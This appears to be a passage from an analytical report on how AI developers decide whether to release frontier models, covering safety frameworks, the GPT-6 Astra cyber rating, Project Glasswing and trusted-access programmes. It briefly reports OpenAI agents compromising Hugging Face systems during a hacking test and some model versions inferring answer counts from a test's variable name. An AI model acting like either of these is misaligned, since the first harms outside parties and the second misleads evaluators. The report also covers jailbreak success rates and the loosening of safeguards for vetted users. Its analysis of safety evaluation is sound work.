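But launching a model to finish testing it exposes the public to any flaws the testers have not found. If the weights are public, the developer also cannot make people install a fix.

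## By what criteria is a capability judged safe for general release?

To turn test results into a release decision, a developer has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to matter, what score should count as a warning, and how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. Developers set out these decisions in policies known as frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reason similarly but differ in what they require and in how far a rival's behaviour can change those requirements.

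### From a feared harm to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a severe harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it and describe a plausible way for AI to cause such harm. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, but still bans using its products to manipulate political views.

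Next, OpenAI sets capability thresholds. One harm it fears is an attack by people who lack the skill to make a biological weapon. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives such novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the "Critical" threshold when it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

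Because asking novices to build weapons would be unsafe, OpenAI uses substitute tests, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. It decides beforehand what score on each test would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and has the best available tools. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies before it decides.

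If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI must show that its safeguards cover each plausible route to the harm. For misuse by malicious users, it can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch attackers before they did too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Safeguards for a model rated High must be ready before release. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, because a thief, a rogue employee or the model itself could cause harm before launch.

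The last step is judging the remaining risk. The advisory group considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the passages on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment.

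### How the three frameworks differ

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
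| Baseline for measuring a model's help | Tools available in 2021 (for biology) | The best AI models of 2023 (for novel weapons) | A world without generative AI (for misuse) |
| What a threshold triggers | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level | Planned protections, plus a stricter standard recommended for the whole industry | Safeguards and an internal review of the remaining risk |
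| Who makes the final decision | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

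One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic promises to apply its existing protections to more kinds of request once a model reaches this threshold. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that even such a team could not reliably jailbreak the model or misuse stolen weights, but it does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

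Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is stronger against an indefinite pause than against a delay of a few weeks, which would reduce a leading company's influence only slightly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it would lose business by pausing.

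Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Both promises depend on what Anthropic can find out about other companies' unreleased models.

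In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability. Its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic stated that the policy had not required this decision.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is worded very broadly. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Applying it requires a forecast of how much damage attackers would do, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe things a tester could watch a model do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws. The broad wording may cover dangers that a more specific definition would miss, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

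Google DeepMind also sets lower alert levels to warn it that a model may reach a threshold before the next full assessment. A model that reaches one of the most serious thresholds needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Marginal uplift and the choice of baseline

The frameworks measure a new model's misuse risk against that of older models, because an attacker who fails with the new model may succeed with an old one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, sets out how to make this comparison. The paper is about open-weight models, but its method works for any release.

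In one method of assessing risk, the analyst first specifies the threat, including who would attack and how, then establishes how great the risk already is without the model and what defences exist. Only then can the analyst estimate the model's marginal uplift, meaning what it adds to the risk, and how easily society could defend against that addition. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Researchers who applied this method to earlier studies of misuse found the evidence too weak to establish how much open models added to the risk.

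Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals attempt 500 attacks of a certain kind. Ten would succeed without AI, 15 with models that are already public, and 30 with a new model that had no safeguards. The new model would therefore add 15 successes to the 15 already possible with public models. If safeguards removed 90% of that increase, 1.5 extra successes would remain, for a total of 16.5.

| Situation | Successful attacks out of 500 | More than without AI | More than with public models |
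|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | – | – |
| Public models only | 15 | 5 | – |
| New model without safeguards | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| New model with safeguards | 16.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the company will accept five extra successes. The same guarded model passes if the baseline is public models, because it adds only 1.5, but fails if the baseline is a world without AI, because it then counts as adding 6.5.

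The comparison with public models better measures the effect of this one release, because withholding the new model would not prevent the five extra attacks that public models already make possible. To measure the total danger the industry has created, the comparison with a world without AI is better. A company that reports only the first comparison can describe its release accurately and still lead readers to underestimate the total risk.

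The example also assumes that the number of attempts stays at 500. AI can make attacks cheaper as well as more likely to succeed. If the guarded model leads criminals to attempt twice as many attacks, 33 will succeed, more than would have succeeded with the unguarded model and 500 attempts. A test that measures only how much a model helps each attacker would miss the increase in attempts.

### When a rival releases first

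The thresholds in the table of frameworks use baselines fixed in the past, so a model cannot fall below them just because other companies have since released similar models. But all three companies can take rivals into account later, when they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Its advisory group can also consider the risk from other companies' models in ordinary release decisions, and the framework does not attach the same conditions to those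 decisions.

Google DeepMind treats rival models as one of several factors in any assessment of misuse. If another company's public model has reached the same threshold and has weaker safeguards, it may conclude that its own release would add little risk. It may relax the protection it recommends for model weights on similar grounds. Unlike OpenAI's clause, these provisions do not require an announcement.

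If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose much of that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with those of its competitors in its published risk report. It must also use the report to explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning about competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report.

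These clauses matter because each release can raise the baseline for the next one. In the example, the guarded model raised the number of successful attacks from 15 to 16.5. If the next company's model adds another 1.5, that company can also truthfully call the increase small. After ten such releases, 30 of the 500 attacks would succeed, the same number as if the first company had released its model without safeguards.

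One careless release can have the same effect immediately. Suppose a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards. Attackers can use that model instead, so the first company's safeguards no longer prevent any attacks, and the company can argue for removing them. If it does, the rival has no reason to add safeguards, because attackers would switch to the first company's model. Each company is right that its own safeguards would prevent no attacks, but 30 attacks succeed when the companies could have kept the number near 16.5 by acting together.

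A fixed baseline prevents this drift because every company has to count from the original ten. But it might lead a careful company to withhold a useful model that would add almost nothing to the danger. One compromise is to judge each release by the risk it adds and set a separate limit on the total risk, though a single company cannot enforce that limit on the others. Anthropic makes a similar point when it argues that third parties should decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough.

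### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its framework. A model qualifies for this rating if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

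OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra exploited these flaws to run arbitrary code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

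Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that began when the browser opened an HTML file, broke out of the barrier meant to contain web pages, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of the first ability, although the examples in the announcement cover only a few products and the threshold requires "many" systems. OpenAI had to use some judgement to conclude that Astra would do as well elsewhere. If the company was wrong, it was more cautious than necessary.

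OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Some of the delay was instead due to a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's frontier training, including some of Astra's. OpenAI paused the training because other OpenAI agents had compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face while taking a hacking test.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it paused work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. Its September announcement described what the safeguards had to achieve, such as robustly preventing attackers from using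 Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, but did not specify how often they could fail and still be adequate.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relied on several safeguards against misuse. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, used classifiers to check for abuse, and made the model more cautious with accounts it considered risky. It also initially limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. OpenAI tested Astra's exploit-writing with Daybreak Blue access, so the scores do not measure what an ordinary customer could do.

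On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it released Astra two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work.

One of the main results OpenAI cited was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This comparison may exaggerate the improvement because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models had written the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were expected to do worse. To check whether Astra had merely learnt to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate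 training data.

An 8.5% failure rate can still be a serious weakness because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be 1 − 0.915^8, or about 51%, though real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that adapted over several messages, and counted the model as passing only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this harder test.

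These tests covered only the model's own refusals. A real attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and avoid losing the account, so attacks should succeed less often than the tests suggest. But OpenAI released the combined system, and the 91.5% figure doesn't measure how well that system works.

Outside evidence on Astra's abilities came three months after the launch. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no intentional way in, and both models did original security research to break it. Sol had never compromised it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, too little to deter most criminals.

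The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating, and the result is especially relevant to the ability to carry out a whole attack. Because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the result confirms that Astra needed strong safeguards but doesn't show whether OpenAI's were strong enough.

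### Why developers still restrict biology

As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology. OpenAI gave it four written tests of laboratory knowledge and compared the results with warning scores based on human experts' performance. Because Astra refused many of the questions, OpenAI also calculated its scores with every refusal counted as a correct answer.

| Test | Warning score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
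|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests, but on one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. That is a sensible precaution, since someone who bypassed the refusals might have received good answers. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between advanced models.

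High scores on such tests do not necessarily mean that a model can help a novice in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The researchers compared how many in each group completed a core set of laboratory tasks related to producing viruses.

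AI made no statistically significant difference to how many participants completed the core tasks, which was 5.2% in the group with AI and 6.6% in the group without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

The trial is good evidence that written tests can exaggerate the danger from novices. It does not show that the help was worthless, because only about nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a real effect. When the researchers combined the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

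Developers have other reasons to keep the restrictions. The trial used models from mid-2025, more than a year before Astra. Its participants were novices, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns funded teams with recent PhDs, who might benefit in different ways. That threshold covers attacks at least as destructive as COVID-19, and even a small increase in the probability of harm on that scale could outweigh the inconvenience to legitimate users.

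These reasons support caution for now, but the restrictions should remain open to change as evidence comes in. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies may change its view that Astra should count as High. A trial with current models, more participants and some trained biologists would be more useful than another written test on which the models outscore experts.

OpenAI did not rate Astra as Critical in biology because the model stayed below the warning scores on all four tests of advanced biological design. OpenAI based these scores partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and said they were difficult to set. It also retired an older test after some versions of the model inferred how many correct answers to look for from a variable name in the test's software.

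### The developer as author, tester and judge

The main criticism of these frameworks is that the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. A company that wants to release a model could set the threshold just above the model's abilities, choose tests it expects the model to fail, or decide that the safeguards are good enough. It could do any of these in good faith, because the evidence is often ambiguous and the company has a commercial reason to read it favourably.

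Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. It considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The July version made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools had made it much faster. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That may be true, but the revision also made the threshold harder to reach.

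In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier Anthropic had published the opposite conclusion about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the company's overall rate of progress. But outsiders can't easily use such a flexible threshold to predict when stricter rules will apply.

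Companies can also assess their own tests. Anthropic aimed to build an automated red-teaming system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with its bounties for biological weapons classifiers. Because the bounties involve outside participants, they are a better benchmark than an internal target, but Anthropic still ran the comparison and declared the result itself.

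Final decisions are the hardest part to check. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisory group's recommendation, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the company's latest changes but criticises the framework for its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

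Developers can reply that they know their models best and have sometimes been stricter than they had to be. OpenAI delayed Astra because of its own rating, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to do so. Anthropic also chose to delay training its next model in November 2026. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described this decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

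These cases show that self-assessment does not always favour release, but they do not establish that it is reliable. Companies publicise their caution, and outsiders rarely learn when a company has wrongly judged a model to be below a threshold.

The frameworks already provide for some outside checks. OpenAI uses independent testers when they are available and it decides a release warrants them. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and see an almost complete report, but Anthropic can make its decision before they finish. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making risk assessments, testing and auditing a legal requirement.

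Outside testing covers only part of the release decision. The UK institute could check OpenAI's rating of Astra because the threshold describes specific abilities. Checking whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimised the risk would be much harder, because the company never specified what result would have been insufficient. A developer could fix this by publishing a target for its safeguards before testing begins and letting outside testers report whether the safeguards met it.

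## Does giving selected users access first reduce harm?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but gave access only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair that software before attackers had a similar model. Seven months later, the public record showed that far more flaws had been reported than fixed. Anthropic's partners had found many more flaws in their own products, but outsiders cannot see repairs to those products.

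### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic withheld the model largely because it could by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, not because the company's scaling policy required it.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples of what the model found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let attackers crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to full control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

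Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier Claude models at turning flaws into working attacks. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find ways of taking over computers remotely and had complete exploits by the next morning.

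Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, on their own software or on open-source projects. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

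### The head-start argument

Early access prevents an attack if defenders find the flaw the attacker would have used, someone fixes it, and users install the fix, all before the attacker gets a comparable ability. But if defenders would have found the flaw just as quickly with a public model, early access made no difference.

Because every step has to succeed, the weakest one limits the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that defenders find 80% of the flaws attackers would later have used and report half of those to people who can fix them. If 40% of the reported flaws get fixed and 70% of the affected computers receive the fix in time, about 11% of the openings would be closed and attackers could still use the other 89%. Finding every flaw would raise the protected share only to 14%, but doubling the share of reported flaws that get fixed would raise it to 22%.

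### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

The first step, finding flaws, went well. By 22 May, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

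Anthropic later put the total for April to July at at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

Outsiders cannot check most of these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was just asking people to trust it. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unfixed flaws would endanger users.

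Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results do not settle this, because they compare Mythos Preview with an older Claude model, not with a competitor's model. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. But that is evidence that it is better at carrying out attacks, which matters more for the danger of releasing the model than for its value to defenders.

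The results for open-source software are easier to check because Anthropic scans many projects itself and lists some of the findings in a public ledger. Human review caused the first delay. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years.

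Most of the vulnerability candidates that people reviewed were real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. Their severity is less certain. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had judged. Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

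The next delay was in fixing the flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the November ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 in two months.

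The ledger probably understates the repairs. In September it listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. Many of the reports had only recently been added to the ledger, so maintainers may have had little time to act on them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that the ledger covers only open-source software and leaves out any repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products.

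VulnCheck's harshest comparison, between 217 fixes and all 37,966 findings, is misleading because most of those findings had not yet been confirmed as real flaws. Even so, 12% is a low share for a project meant to speed up repairs. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average presumably excluded unpatched flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

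Anthropic responded in October with OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that want it. It sends maintainers bug reports that no person has reviewed (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This shortens the queue at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but low-severity, and nine were undecided. One project is a small sample, but the results show how much work unreviewed reports can create.

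Companies patched their own code faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these companies could fix their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This suggests that paid staff with a weaker public model may fix more flaws than overworked volunteers who receive reports from a stronger one. Anthropic's initial spending did not reflect this, since the credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations.

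A fix protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic's counts don't show how many have done so. InfoQ reports a programmer's concern that hundreds of millions of devices with built-in software cannot easily be updated. Publishing a fix could make such devices less safe, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations expected that in the near term attackers using AI would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

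VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two so far. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the important flaws in time, or because attackers did not yet have a comparable model. As with GPT-2, we cannot tell from the absence of harm which explanation is right.

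### How long did the head start last?

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Some arrived sooner. In August, about four months after Mythos Preview's launch, Z.ai announced the open-weight GLM-5.3 and claimed that it rivalled top American models in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating its hacking ability Critical.

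These dates give only a rough idea of the lag. Z.ai's claim is not a measurement, and a model that scores well on benchmarks may still fail at a long attack. Astra had safeguards that attackers would first have had to get past. So did Anthropic's own Fable 5, which made a model of this class generally available after only two months. A reasonable estimate of the head start over attackers who could not get around such safeguards is four to five months.

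That was long enough for some repairs. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a fix appears sooner, they publish about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April and the maintainers fixed it in two weeks, users would have had until early June to update, well before GLM-5.3's release. A flaw still unreviewed in October was not fixed in time.

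The protected period can also end earlier for an individual flaw, because someone else may find it with an older model or no model. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Garrity blames the rise on long delays before reporting. If other well-meaning researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers may be finding them too.

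Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's 90-day disclosure window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and that Anthropic made it because AI has made others more likely to find the same flaws. Keeping a flaw secret protects users less if attackers are about to discover it anyway. But many reported flaws are still unfixed, so a shorter deadline could also make more of them public before a patch exists.

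### How trusted access works

Anthropic chose the first organisations in Project Glasswing, whereas users can apply to join trusted access programmes. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval changes the responses users get to requests about a publicly known flaw in React, popular software for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It refused to try the exploit on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work, agreed to.

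OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. A model usually cannot determine whether a user has permission to attack a website, so OpenAI relies on vetting users beforehand.

By November, OpenAI had organised its programme into two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, has had three tiers since October.

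| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals |
| Authorised attacks on systems, to test them | Red Team Access, for organisations, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for organisations |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, for Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval |
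| Strongest general models at the first tier | Includes Mythos 5.2, with many attack tasks still blocked | Includes Astra, but only with standard safeguards |
| Work for customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed under Daybreak; a separate partner programme exists |

To pass vetting for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must also show that they do red-team work, for example through professional certifications or published research. They must confirm that they run background checks, use devices the organisation controls and limit outgoing network connections.

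Account security matters because a criminal who steals a vetted user's login gets the same access as that user. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and, from 15 December 2026, a phishing-resistant form of it. It already requires customers to replace their software's access keys at least every seven days. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, and keeps the relaxed safeguards off until the user or an administrator turns them on. Neither company lets customers resell access.

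Both companies continue to monitor approved users and forbid some activities altogether. Anthropic's prohibitions include extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. OpenAI's safeguards for trusted users of GPT-5.5 still blocked activities such as credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time.

The Hacker News reported a test of Anthropic's access tiers that ran 50 attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without any safeguards. If a Red Team user turned out to be a criminal, these safeguards would have provided no protection on these tasks, and Anthropic would have had to catch the user through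 vetting or monitoring.

### Trusted access in biology

In June Anthropic announced plans for a similar programme in biology. It would let a small number of researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. Fable 5 is a general model, whereas OpenAI has a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

The restrictions in this field clearly limit useful research. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of its experts' drug design work about ten times faster, and that nine of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong candidates. But at launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

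One of Anthropic's tests shows why it did not lift these safeguards for everyone. The company asked models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Its strongest models did better than specialised protein models, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. That ability could help researchers improve a therapy or help someone design a dangerous virus.

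The head-start argument is weaker in biology, which has no close equivalent of a software patch. A company can fix a browser flaw and send the update to every user, but researchers cannot protect everyone from a new virus in a few weeks. Early access may help them develop vaccines or treatments, but these then need trials and manufacturing. For now, the better argument for trusted access in biology is that it allows some of the research that broad restrictions would prevent.

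### Safety measure or sales strategy?

Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", and OpenAI's Sam Altman described the promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Some commenters quoted by InfoQ suspected that the model was too expensive to offer widely. Limited access can be good business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with access might build products that a competitor without it could not match, and the developer decides which companies get access.

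Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but thought the caution was justified this time. He checked OpenBSD's public code and found a recent fix that matched Anthropic's account of the 27-year-old flaw. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said, independently of Anthropic, that AI-generated security reports had changed from obviously poor to good within about a month.

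Altman's criticism also applies to OpenAI. About two weeks after his remark, the company released GPT-5.5-Cyber only to selected defenders of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's later actions fit both a safety motive and a commercial one. It gave partners free credits, widened access and released a model with safeguards to the public in June, which a company trying to keep its product exclusive would have had less reason to do. But in August it made scans by Mythos 5 a feature of Claude Security, which only customers on its Enterprise plans could use. The commercial benefit does not make the safety argument wrong, but it does mean that the company should not be the only judge of who deserves access.

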